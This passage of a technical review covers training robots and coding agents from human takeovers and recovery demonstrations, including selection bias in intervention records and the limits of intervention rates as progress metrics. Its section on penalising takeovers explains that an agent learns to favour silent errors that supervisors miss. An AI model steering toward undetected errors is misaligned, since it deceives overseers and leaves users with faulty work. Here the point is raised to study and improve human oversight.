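AutoIntervene was compared with human gating and with further full demonstrations on seven real tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes. Each success rate is an average over the tasks, with 25 unassisted runs per task.

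| Training data | Mean success | Additional control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 full demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| The same, plus 10 full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| The same 30, plus two rounds of human-gated takeovers | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| The same 30, plus two rounds of AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

AutoIntervene raised mean success by 49.1 percentage points and used about 74% less additional control time than the further full demonstrations. Control time excludes the time operators spent watching or waiting. Takeovers beat further full demonstrations under both gating rules, so much of the advantage came from starting in states the agent had reached, regardless of who chose those states.

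Tang and Zhi attribute AutoIntervene's lead over human gating partly to how control returns to the agent. With human gating, a person has to judge that the robot has recovered and then press a button, so the recorded segment may continue into states the agent already handles. If the robot recovers after four seconds and the person hands back control two seconds late, the last third of the segment shows nothing the agent needed to learn. New segments supply a fixed third of the training examples, so every example from those extra two seconds takes the place of a more useful one.

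This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for instance by trimming the ends of the human-gated segments and retraining. The two rules also started takeovers at different moments. Shorter takeovers can't be the whole explanation, because in the first round of towel folding AutoIntervene used more human control than human gating (61 seconds against 36) and still had a higher success rate (76% against 60%).

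Tang and Zhi tested the timing separately by moving a box 5 cm so that the robot would fail to grasp its lid. In ten such runs, AutoIntervene called the operator after every failure and returned control correctly every time. It raised no false alarms in ten normal runs. Their adaptation of LazyDAgger detected only 40% of the failures and raised false alarms in 80% of the normal runs. It also never returned control, because the agent's planned actions still differed from the operator's during the recovery. A disagreement threshold can thus keep a person in control for too long, though SafeDAgger's rule returned control too soon in the fabric experiment.

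### When software provides the help too

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, used software to choose the timing and to supply most of the corrections. Their robots learn by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through rewards instead of by copying an expert. A scheduler chooses among three controllers:

- the agent's own policy
- a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration
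- a task-specific program that combines movements and gripper actions

Each controller runs for a limited time before the scheduler chooses again, so the scheduler decides when to hand back control the same way it makes any other choice. It learns which controller works best in each situation from the task's rewards, with penalties for using help and for running any controller for a long time.

A scheduler that learns early to rely on help may give the agent few chances to act, which leaves little evidence of whether the agent has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore set aside periods when the agent must act alone. These periods get longer when the agent does well and shorter when it strays too far or becomes unsafe.

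On five real-robot tasks, the trained agents succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a method in which people provided the corrections. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% with the other method, though software and people together still controlled 56% of the steps. On a ring-moving task, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

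Learning when to help accounted for only part of the method's success. When Lin and colleagues replaced the scheduler's learned choices with fixed probabilities, success fell from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. Without the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both tasks. The method therefore needs a program that can already do much of the task, but developers often use human demonstrations because they don't have one.

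The periods without help could also be useful with human experts, because a person who always takes over at the same difficult moment never finds out whether the agent has learned to handle it.

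## What do records of human interventions leave out?

When a developer retrains an agent on human takeovers, the supervisor has chosen the sample, usually without meaning to. The supervisor stepped in when something looked wrong, to stop a robot from dropping a mug or a coding agent from breaking a program. But many mistakes don't look wrong at the time, and few of those are recorded. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when a case's characteristics affect whether it is recorded.

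### Ninety visible errors and ten silent ones

Let d(s) be how often the system visits state s, and g(s) the probability that a person takes over there. The share of recorded corrections that come from state s is then

r(s) = d(s)g(s) / Σ d(s′)g(s′)

where the sum runs over all states and equals the overall takeover rate. If g were the same everywhere, it would cancel out, and the corrections would cover states in the same proportions as the system visits them. Neither human supervisors nor most automatic gating rules work like that.

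Suppose a coding agent makes 100 visible errors, such as edits that crash the program, and 100 silent ones, such as rounding mistakes that no test covers. If the developer catches 90 of the visible errors and 10 of the silent ones, visible errors will outnumber silent ones nine to one in the training data, even though the agent made both equally often.

The standard statistical remedy is to weight each record by 1/g. Each visible error then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each silent one as 1/0.1, or 10, so both kinds again add up to 100. The balance comes at a price, which statisticians measure with the effective sample size:

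(Σw)² / Σw² = 200² / (90 × 1.11² + 10 × 10²) ≈ 36

where w is the weight of a record. The 100 weighted records are about as informative as 36 records from a fair sample. Half of the total weight rests on only ten corrections, so if the developer got one of those wrong, the agent learns that mistake ten times over.

Weighting also requires g, the share of silent errors that people catch, which the developer can't calculate from the takeovers alone. If people caught 10 of 100 silent errors, somebody has to find the other 90 before the developer can calculate g. If people never catch silent errors, there are no records of them to weight, and collecting more takeovers for visible errors won't help.

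### Late takeovers, silence and borrowed states

Some distortions remain even when a person notices the mistake. In the refund example, the agent edited the wrong file at turn 8 and the developer took over at turn 12. The correction appears in the data at turn 12, and weighting the data differently can't move it back to turn 8.

Operators are also inconsistent about when they take over. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked each time when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

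A second distortion arises because some training methods keep the agent's actions from periods when nobody intervened and treat them as acceptable. In the example with 200 errors, the 90 silent errors that the developer missed would enter the data as good behaviour, against 10 corrections. People also leave some errors they notice uncorrected because intervening takes effort, the damage looks small, or the agent may still recover.

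The last distortion concerns states that exist only because a person acted earlier. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe a person and a robot who share a task as a single team policy:

π_team = I × π_human + (1 − I) × π_robot

where I is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. The density d(s) in the recorded data belongs to this team. Suppose a robot drops half of the mugs it picks up, and a person puts each one back in its gripper. The data will contain as many attempts at pouring as at picking up. Alone, the robot would get to pour only half as often, and it would spend the rest of its time with a mug on the floor. Weighting by 1/g recovers how often the team visits each state, which isn't how often the robot would.

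In one set of experiments, the operator rescued every attempt, so all the recorded attempts ended in success. Liu and colleagues, who ran the experiments, suspect this is one reason a standard reinforcement-learning method did badly on the data. Such methods learn the value of a state from the outcomes that follow it, and the data included no failures.

### What makes people step in

To correct for this selection, a developer needs a model of when supervisors intervene. Researchers have often assumed that supervisors react to bad actions one at a time. For example, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) simulated a supervisor who takes over with a high probability, such as 0.95, when the expert's action would be better than the agent's by more than a set margin.

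Teegavarapu and colleagues compared this assumption with how people actually behave. Eight participants who were familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs included about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task, whose value function, V*, estimated how close the arm was to success at any moment.

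When people took over, the arm's current action was on average about as good, compared with the best available one, as at other times. The difference lay in the preceding steps. People tended to step in after V* had levelled off or fallen, which means that they were responding to stalled progress. The researchers turned this into a progress-aware model:

- if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, the person takes over with probability α
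- otherwise, the person takes over with probability β

Here k is the number of steps the person looks back, and δ is the least progress they will tolerate. In tasks like these, V* is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps left to the goal and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, an arm 50 steps from the goal has a value of 0.605. If five steps later it is 45 steps away, the value has risen by 0.031. If it has hovered in place, the value hasn't changed. If it has dropped the object and is now 80 steps away, the value has fallen by 0.157. With δ at 0.01, the last two cases count as stalled.

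This finding complicates the weighting formula, because g depends on both the state and how the robot reached it. When a gripper is beside a can, a person may do nothing if it got there smoothly but take over if it has hovered there for ten seconds. The problem is smaller for language-model agents, whose state already includes their history.

The finding may not generalise widely. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress", but it isn't clear whether the researchers told them to do this. If they did, the result partly shows that people followed instructions.

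The model also predicts individual takeovers far from precisely. On held-out human data, it caught 61% of the steps where people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predicted interventions were real. A model that used only the quality of the current action caught 45% of those steps, and 11% of its predictions were right. For random guesses made at the rate at which people intervened, both figures were 8%.

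Four participants supervised six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. When the progress-aware model replaced the participants, the ranking was the same. Two random orderings of six items match only once in 720 tries on average, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But three of the algorithms were close variants of one another, and four different participants might have put similar algorithms in a different order. The model could also get every success rate wrong and still rank the algorithms correctly.

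The participants' corrections were often poor. By the reference policy's estimates, the average human action during a takeover left the arm 3.16 times as far from the goal, in steps, as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. During 83% of takeovers, the arm progressed more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and 30% of takeovers left it further from the goal than when the person stepped in. These estimates may underrate good routes that differ from the reference policy's, such as grasping an object from the other side. But that applies to ordinary demonstrations too, so it doesn't obviously explain why takeovers scored worse. A likelier reason is that people took over in awkward positions they hadn't chosen.

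### The cost of stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built a model of takeovers that includes the person's effort. They point out that someone watching a household robot will step in sooner if it is heading for a glass jar than for a plastic one, because the possible damage is greater. The person also has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect it to do. For a person who would choose action a themselves, the model is

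P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where Q(s, a) is the value of the person's own action, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ converts a number into a probability, with Φ(1) = 84% and Φ(−1) = 16%. Suppose the person's action would be 3 points better than the one they expect from the robot. If c is 2, they take over 84% of the time, and if c is 4, only 16% of the time. The robot's mistake is the same in both cases. Silence therefore shows only that the expected gain probably wasn't worth the effort, and this is how Korkmaz and Bıyık's training method uses it.

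Ten people aged 20 to 28 tested the model by supervising a real robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. They first watched three attempts to learn what the robot could do. Nobody told them how often to intervene, and they did so about 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds or a rule that always guessed "no takeover".

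In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people controlled about 20% of the steps. The takeover rate isn't a fixed human trait, and a value of g measured with one robot and one set of controls won't carry over to another. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether a failure is recoverable. The evidence on stalled progress suggests this is a serious gap. Their other main assumption is that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, but three short attempts may not be enough for them to learn this.

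### Giving corrections more weight

The simplest way to use takeovers better is to give them more weight in training. Mandlekar and colleagues got their best results on the coffee-machine and rod-threading tasks with Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which draws half of each training batch from human takeovers and half from everything else. If people controlled 5% of the steps, each human step counts 19 times as much as each of the others. When the researchers pooled the same kinds of data without this balancing, success on the threading task was 74.7% instead of 87.3%.

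IWR assumes that people take over at bottlenecks, where the robot must make a precise series of movements, and hand back control once the robot is past them. This makes sense for inserting a coffee pod, where failure is easy to see. IWR also assumes that the agent's other actions are worth keeping.

Sirius, the system of Liu and colleagues, drops part of the second assumption. It sorts the data into full demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary robot actions, and the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover. Those 15 actions span about two seconds, which was the operators' average reaction time. Each kind of data gets the weight

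w = desired share / actual share

The desired share is one half for takeovers and zero for the steps before them. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot actions make up the rest. Each category's weight is its desired share divided by its actual share. Suppose the data contain 10% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% steps before takeovers and 75% ordinary robot actions. The weights are then 1 for demonstrations, 5 for takeovers, 0 for the steps before them and about 0.53 for ordinary robot actions.

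On two simulated and two real tasks, Sirius beat IWR after three rounds of training, and removing the special weight for any one kind of data made the policies worse. But only one operator supervised each task, so a two-second window may not suit other people. The operator in the video test whose marks sometimes differed by over three seconds would need a longer window. In the refund example, dropping the last two turns before the takeover would still leave the wrong edit at turn 8 in the data as an action to copy.

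Neither method corrects the imbalance between visible and silent errors. Both multiply every takeover by the same number, so 90 visible corrections and 10 silent ones stay at a ratio of nine to one. Weighting by 1/g would give the two kinds different weights, but it needs information about missed errors that these methods don't collect.

### Learning from the takeover itself

A takeover is also a sign that something went wrong, whatever the person did next. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use this by training a network to give each action a cost, C(s, a), instead of directly copying the expert. The agent always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each part of an attempt places a different condition on the costs:

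1. Actions well before a takeover count as good enough, so their cost should be at most a threshold B.
2. Actions just before a takeover count as bad, so their cost should be above B.
3. In states where the expert has control, the expert's action should cost less than any alternative.

The first condition requires only that the agent act well enough for the expert to leave it alone, even if the expert would act differently. In driving tests with a human expert, the method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control. The theory treats an attempt as over once the expert steps in, so that states the human caused don't affect the estimate of where the agent goes.

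The method assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the agent leaves the good-enough region. The developer can choose how much of the run before a takeover to mark as bad, but a poor choice can mislabel turns. In the refund example, marking the last fifth of the agent's 11 turns as bad covers only turns 10 and 11, so the edit at turn 8 is labeled "good enough".

RLIF, a method from Luo and colleagues, gives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, then trains the agent by reinforcement learning. It doesn't need a fixed window, because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account and so spreads the penalty back to earlier actions that tend to lead to a takeover. In the refund example, the −1 falls on turn 11. If future rewards are discounted by 1% per turn, the wrong edit at turn 8 has a value of about −0.97 if it reliably leads to the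 same takeover. An edit to refunds.py that leads to no takeover has a value of 0. The agent needs enough varied attempts to learn this difference.

This approach can work even when the person's corrections are bad. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake late and hard instead of avoiding the danger. In simulation, they paired the method with weak computer-generated experts and scored the results on a scale where 100 is the level of a strong reference expert.

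| Task and expert's own level | RLIF, takeovers at poor actions | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The agents far surpassed their experts when takeovers were well timed but did worse when they were random, because the penalties no longer marked bad actions. RLIF therefore depends heavily on people intervening at the right moments. On a real robot with a human operator, it learned to insert a peg with 100% success in about 20 minutes. But it failed to learn within the allotted training time in a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, where four people supervised it, and it was unreliable on small simulated datasets in Korkmaz and Bıyık's tests.

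Penalising takeovers also teaches an agent to choose silent errors over visible ones, and better timing won't fix this. In the example with 200 errors, a visible error leads to a takeover 90% of the time and a silent one 10% of the time, so their expected penalties are 0.9 and 0.1.

Teegavarapu and colleagues take the opposite approach and give a small bonus for steps under human control, as a hint about where to explore. If the value of this bonus spread to the steps before the takeover, the agent would learn that getting stuck is rewarded. To avoid this, their method, Q-OIL, trains two value estimates. One predicts future task reward without the bonus, and the other adds the bonus for the current step only. On a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL completed the task in 50% of tests, compared with 0% for the same method without the bonus. It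 also needed 17 takeovers during training instead of 36.

### Inconsistent signals and stated reasons

Zhang and colleagues accept that people will step in at different moments, so they try to make training less sensitive to the timing. Their agent gets +10 for completing a task and −1 for the step before a takeover. The value network predicts a range of possible total rewards for each action instead of a single average, and the agent chooses actions based on the lower end of that range.

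Suppose one action always leads to a total of 4, while another leads to −1 half of the time and 10 the other half. The second has the higher average, 4.5, but the agent compares the averages of the worse halves, which are 4 and −1, so it picks the first. This steers it away from actions that sometimes provoke a takeover, even if the person doesn't react every time. GAINS had a 22% higher success rate than RLIF in tests. The reward for success should also discourage silent errors, if the person or system judging success can detect them. The agent still can't learn from an error that no person or success check flags.

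Another option is to ask people why they took over. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a robot's operator corrects a mistake and describes it in a sentence, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate".

 The system then works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the description and the images from just before the takeover, and identifies the objects that matter.
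2. It proposes a rule in two parts. One says when the rule applies, such as during placement, and the other gives a cost for breaking it, such as how far the mug tilts.
3. The system checks the rule against all the recorded corrections of the same kind. It sets the alarm threshold at the lowest cost seen just before any of those takeovers.
4. When the robot next works alone, its unchanged policy proposes several actions, and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

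With five to eight corrections per task, this raised average task progress on real robots to 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. A stated reason such as "keep the mug upright" can cover situations that the recorded movements don't, because it also applies to other mugs and tables. The threshold still depends on when people take over. If they take over late, the mug may already be tilting badly throughout the recorded window, and the system will set the threshold too high.

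### Checking at random

All of these methods start from moments that a person or a rule chose. Checking some moments at random is the most direct way to find out what the methods miss. Some language-model experiments already pick the takeover turn at random, though for a different purpose.

Suppose the developer also inspects a random 10% of the coding agent's actions, carefully enough to recognise any error. The chance of catching an error rises from g to g + (1 − g) × 0.1, which is 91% for visible errors and 19% for silent ones. After weighting, the effective sample size grows from about 36 to about 63. If people would otherwise never catch silent errors, the developer would find about 10 of the 100 through random checks. Weighting would then be possible, with an effective sample size of about 36.

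The checks can also be used to estimate g. If they find 20 silent errors and the developer had already caught 2 of them, g for silent errors is about 0.1, which gives a weight of 10. This estimate is imprecise, since the weight would have been 20 if the developer had caught 1 and 5 if they had caught 4. Even a careful check also won't reveal an error whose effects appear only weeks later.

Random checks need a separate label in the data. Otherwise, a method such as RLIF would penalise whatever the agent was doing at the time, which is roughly the problem that random takeovers caused in the simulations.

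### When fewer takeovers don't mean a better agent

Developers often take a falling intervention rate as a sign of progress. Liu and colleagues measured workload as the share of steps under human control, and this share fell over successive rounds as their policies improved. They knew the improvement was real because they had also tested the policies alone. Without such tests, a falling rate is ambiguous, because the rate is the sum of d(s)g(s) over all states and falls when either factor does.

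In the coding example, the developer first took over 100 times for 200 errors. Suppose retraining removes 90 of the visible errors and none of the silent ones. The developer now catches 9 visible errors and 10 silent ones, so takeovers fall by 81%, while errors fall by only 45%. Or suppose the agent doesn't improve at all, but the developer gets tired or comes to trust it and catches only 45 of the visible errors, along with the same 10 silent ones. Takeovers fall from 100 to 55, and the agent still makes 200 errors. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may save money but can make a robot less safe if it doesn't get help it needs.

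The intervention rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to the agent's quality. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that as people gain experience, they stop reviewing each action and instead let the agent run, intervening when needed. The share of sessions in which users approve all actions automatically rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. The interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9% over the same range of experience, according to jc-aiwiki.

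Experienced users who interrupt more often don't necessarily have a worse agent. A new user who approves each action can reject a bad one before it runs, so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which The Decoder mentions as a possible reason that sessions have become longer. The figures don't show how many errors either group missed, so we can't tell from them which style of supervision catches more.

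### What to write down

Most of these problems are easier to handle if the developer records more than the human actions.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every attempt in full, including those nobody interrupted | Finding missed errors and calculating takeover rates |
| Who chose each action, and which version of the agent was running | Separating states the agent reached alone from those it reached with help |
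| Whether the person was watching live, approving each action or waiting for an alert, and how many agents they had | Comparing takeover rates only under similar supervision |
| When the person noticed a problem, when they took control, and where they think it began | Tracing a late takeover back to the original mistake |
| The reason for the takeover, in a sentence | Telling a dangerous action from a slow one or a matter of taste |
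| Whether the takeover was the person's choice, an automatic call or a random check, and the probability of any random check | Weighting the records, and keeping random checks from counting as penalties |
| The final result, from a test that doesn't rely on the supervisor's silence | Telling successful quiet attempts from failed ones |

Developers with limited storage may be tempted to keep only the attempts in which a human took over, but if they do, they can't check the deleted attempts for errors that nobody noticed. Discarding the least-interrupted attempts first is still a good way to choose what to train on. When Liu and colleagues did this to cap their training data at 500 attempts, the policies learned faster and did as well as, or better than, policies trained on all the data.

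## Can a demonstration start somewhere between the expert's path and the agent's failure?

A takeover shows the agent how to get out of trouble it actually got into, but someone has to run the flawed agent, watch it and notice the problem. A full demonstration requires none of this, but it contains almost no situations that the expert has to recover from. Researchers have tried to collect examples from the states in between by altering recordings, disturbing the expert, staging failures by hand, or having the operator return a failing robot to a familiar state before continuing.

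### Moving the camera

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau trained ALVINN, an early self-driving van, on camera images recorded while a person drove. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the images included no examples of steering back from the side. To add them, Pomerleau's software made 14 shifted and rotated versions of each image, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres off course or turned by up to 6 degrees.

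The software also gave each altered image a new steering direction, one that would bring the van to the point the driver had been aiming for. If that point was 20 metres straight ahead and the altered image put the van 1 metre too far right, the new direction was towards a point 20 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. The network learned to follow a road from about five minutes of human driving.

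Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, did much the same at NVIDIA with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras gave real off-centre views, and software simulated the shifts in between. They labelled these views with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. On a typical local drive the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. The 2016 paper doesn't compare this with training on the centre camera alone, but *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later paper on the project, reports that experiments confirmed the benefit of the shifted images.

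These examples take no extra expert time, because nobody drives from the shifted positions, but their labels come from geometry instead of a person. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), which used the same method in a simulator, the labels mark the middle of the lane, not the route an expert would take to get back to it. The network also learns to recover only from errors as large as the shifts. And the method needs a formula for the right action from a displaced position, which doesn't exist for a mug slipping out of a gripper or a coding agent that has edited the wrong file.

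### Disturbing the controls

Another option is to push the expert off course during the demonstration and let them recover. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does this by adding random noise to the expert's commands. For example, if a person steering a robot arm commands a move of 3 cm to the left, the noise might make it 4 cm, and the person would correct the overshoot with the next command. The training data contain the commands the person intended, without the noise, so the agent gets examples of small recoveries but doesn't learn to copy the noise.

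The noise should resemble the errors the trained agent will make, which nobody knows until the agent has been trained. DART gets around this by working in rounds:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and the developer trains a policy on them.
2. The developer compares the policy's actions with the expert's on demonstrations kept out of training.
3. The noise takes on the pattern of these errors. If the policy errs more sideways than forwards, so does the noise.
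4. The developer scales the noise to match a guess about the final policy's error.
5. The expert gives more demonstrations with this noise, and the developer retrains on everything.

In symbols, the noise has the covariance matrix

Σ = α / (T · tr Σ̂) × Σ̂

where Σ̂ holds the average squared errors in each direction and how they vary together, tr Σ̂ is their sum over all directions, T is the number of steps, and α is the developer's guess at the final policy's total squared error. Suppose the policy's typical error is 2 cm sideways and 0.5 cm forwards, and the two are unrelated. The squared errors are 4 and 0.25, or 4.25 per step. If the developer expects three times as much from the final policy, the noise gets squared sizes of 12 and 0.75, which means typical nudges of about 3.5 cm and 0.9 cm.

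DART did as well as DAgger in four simulated movement tasks where the expert was a trained network. On the hardest task, moving a humanoid figure, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise DART adds lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. This difference matters on a real robot, where running a bad policy can cause damage.

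Four people with robotics experience then taught a real robot to push groceries aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations, the first 10 without noise. Policies trained with DART succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for behaviour cloning. The paper's summary reports this as a 62% improvement, which is the relative gain. With a larger noise setting, the success rate was 72%, and Laskey and colleagues suspect that the nudges had become too strong for people to handle. The study shows that noise improved on ordinary demonstrations, but it didn't test human relabelling or takeovers.

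### Why plain noise can be enough

The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors can grow exponentially in unstable systems seemed to leave training on states the agent reaches as the only option. But Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that noisy demonstrations also avoid the exponential growth, without anyone running the agent during data collection. Half of the demonstrations are normal, and half include random noise of a fixed size. The agent's total squared deviation from the expert's path is then at most on the order of

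T × (error on the demonstrations) / (size of the noise)²

The noise doesn't have to be fitted to the agent's errors, because both enter through the controls and the system amplifies or shrinks them in the same directions. Suppose a 1 mm push grows to 10 mm in one direction but fades to 0.1 mm in another. The noisy demonstrations will contain many examples of the expert correcting large deviations in the first direction and almost none in the second, where the agent hardly needs them.

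The normal demonstrations are necessary because noise also shifts the whole path. An agent trained only on noisy runs learns the area around the expert's path better than the path itself.

In simulations with trained networks as experts, this one-off method did about as well as DAgger and DART. Plain noise did badly in the 2017 experiments, probably because it was larger. Laskey and colleagues gave the noise a standard deviation of 1 in every control and included almost no clean demonstrations. In one of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, the strongest noise moved each control by only about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

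The proof assumes that the expert can stabilize the system and that small changes have smooth effects. The second assumption often fails when a gripper touches something. Zhang and colleagues also warn that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous robots. Human demonstrators also don't follow a fixed rule based only on the current state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested the noise with a scripted expert whose actions depended on more than the current state. Success rose at some settings, but there was no clear sign that the robot could manage with shorter stretches of blind execution. The paper points out that noise can hide the expert's intentions from an agent trying to infer them from recent movements.

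*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) uses a model to generate new observations and matching actions from existing demonstrations, without disturbing the expert. Nobody has to choose a noise level by hand, but all the generated data derives from states the expert showed.

### Moving the objects and staging failures

Small nudges won't make an object roll away or a lid jam. To include larger mishaps, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had a second person interfere while the first operated the robot in *Adversarial Data Collection*. When the gripper came within 15 cm of a piece of fruit, the second person moved or turned the fruit. The second person also changed the instructions midway, for example by naming a different plate.

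At the most difficult table height, a policy trained on 80 disturbed demonstrations succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 13% for one trained on 120 ordinary demonstrations. The two datasets had similar numbers of video frames. But only the disturbed demonstrations included different table heights, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the disturbances contributed.

The disturbed set also took more work than its elapsed time suggests. Recording and labelling took about 73 minutes, compared with 70 for the ordinary set, but two people took part in the recording, which brings the total to about 127 person-minutes.

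People can also set up a failure and record only the recovery. This is slow with a robot, because the operator has to arrange the scene, check it, steer the robot through the recovery and reset everything. In *EgoRecovery*, people instead performed the recoveries with their own hands while a camera recorded what they saw. This produced about ten times as many usable recoveries per hour, so collecting 300 by hand took roughly as long as collecting 30 with the robot.

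Hands don't move like grippers, however. Adding the 300 recordings to ordinary robot demonstrations gave a recovery rate of only 5% on inserting a cup brush and 10% on sweeping a table. The full method also uses 50 recoveries recorded on the robot. It learns when to correct and how much movement remains from the human recordings, and which way to move and how to make contact from the robot data. This did better than training on the robot recoveries without the human ones.

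Hu and colleagues object to staging failures because the ones people invent may not be the ones the agent produces. A simulator allows a compromise. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, a failure that a robot policy caused is restored in simulation, and each loose object is then moved by up to 2 cm in each horizontal direction. This turns one real failure into many starting states without anyone having to invent them. Liu and colleagues used these variations to test policies, but the same procedure could supply starting states for demonstrations.

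### Back up, then try again

*RaC*, the method of Hu and colleagues, starts demonstrations from real failures but requires the operator to back out of the failure before continuing the task. Its name stands for recovery and correction, the two steps of the clean-up from turn 12 in the refund example. After a takeover at step t, a recovery segment ends in a state that the full demonstrations visit before step t, and a correction segment ends in a state they visit after step t. If a robot misses a shirt's collar with a hanger, drawing the hanger back is recovery and pushing it through the collar is correction.

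Every operator takeover must contain a recovery followed by a correction that completes the current sub-task. The attempt must then end, even if other sub-tasks remain. The system shows operators where to return the robot by overlaying a heat map on the camera image, marking where the grippers were most often in the original demonstrations.

Backing up to a familiar position before retrying is arguably easier for the agent to learn than finishing from the failed position, though it undoes progress and a skilled operator could often have finished from there. Anywhere above the shirt is a good place for the hanger to be before trying again, but only a narrow range of positions gets it through the collar. The agent already has many examples of what to do from the familiar position, and the correction adds another. If the operator corrects directly from the failed position, the agent has to learn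 a precise movement from a state it has rarely seen.

The agent can then retry. Let p be its chance of completing a sub-task on one attempt, and r its chance of getting back to a familiar state after a failed attempt. With up to three attempts, it succeeds with probability

p(1 + q + q²), where q = (1 − p)r

If p is 0.75 and r is 0.8, then q is 0.2 and the chance of completing a sub-task rises from 75% to 93%. The shirt task has five sub-tasks, so the chance of finishing it rises from 24% to 70%. To match that without retries, the robot would have to get each sub-task right on the first attempt 93% of the time.

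Hu and colleagues note that the chance of never succeeding shrinks exponentially with the number of retries, which is true only if recovery always works. With r at 0.8, the robot eventually succeeds only 94% of the time, even with unlimited attempts, because one failed attempt in five leaves it stuck. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. If the robot missed because it can't see the collar properly, it will probably miss again.

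Later work separates recovery from the task. *Recova* (2026) gives the robot recovery skills it can use in any task where the same failure occurs, such as a ring catching on the tip of a peg. A person demonstrates a new skill only when neither the task policy nor the existing skills can make progress. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), the robot predicts milestones in advance and heads for one of them after a disturbance. The paper shows cases on real robots where this worked and replanning from the disturbed state failed.

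### Five hours of shirts

Hu and colleagues tested *RaC* on one simulated assembly task and on three real tasks with a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a container lid and packing a takeaway box. After an initial set of full demonstrations, operators did several rounds of takeovers, with retraining after each. Each evaluation used 60 trials for the real tasks and 100 for the simulated one.

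After training on five hours of data, the final shirt policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 87%. *ALOHA Unleashed*, the earlier project with 5,345 shirt-hanging demonstrations, had reached 75% on a similar task. That falls within the interval, so the two success rates are effectively the same and the interesting difference is in the training data.

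That difference is hard to measure precisely. The 89 hours usually given for the earlier project is an estimate based on one minute per demonstration. It doesn't include the 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task that the project's policy also trained on. The projects used different robots and different policies. The five hours exclude runs in which the *RaC* robot succeeded unaided, though an operator presumably had to watch those too.

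The comparisons on the same robot are more informative. *RaC* did better than HG-DAgger-style takeovers on all three real tasks, and those takeovers did better than the same amount of full demonstrations. On shirt hanging, *RaC* needed at most half as much human data as full demonstrations. This saving is substantial, though far smaller than the ratio of 89 hours to five. It was measured on only one task because scaling up full demonstrations on all three would have taken too many resources.

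When operators weren't required to recover first, they mostly continued with the task. In the simulated task, ordinary takeovers contained three to ten times as many correction frames as recovery frames, compared with one to two times as many under *RaC*. Full demonstrations contain even less recovery. In a sample from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, only 3.7% of episodes included any.

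Ending the attempt after the takeover keeps the data free of later states that the robot would reach only because a person helped. It also leaves more of the budget for the early sub-tasks, which the robot has to complete before it can attempt the later ones. In the simulation, stopping early led to better policies, but the test compared two versions without the recover-first rule, so it doesn't show how much stopping early adds to the complete method.

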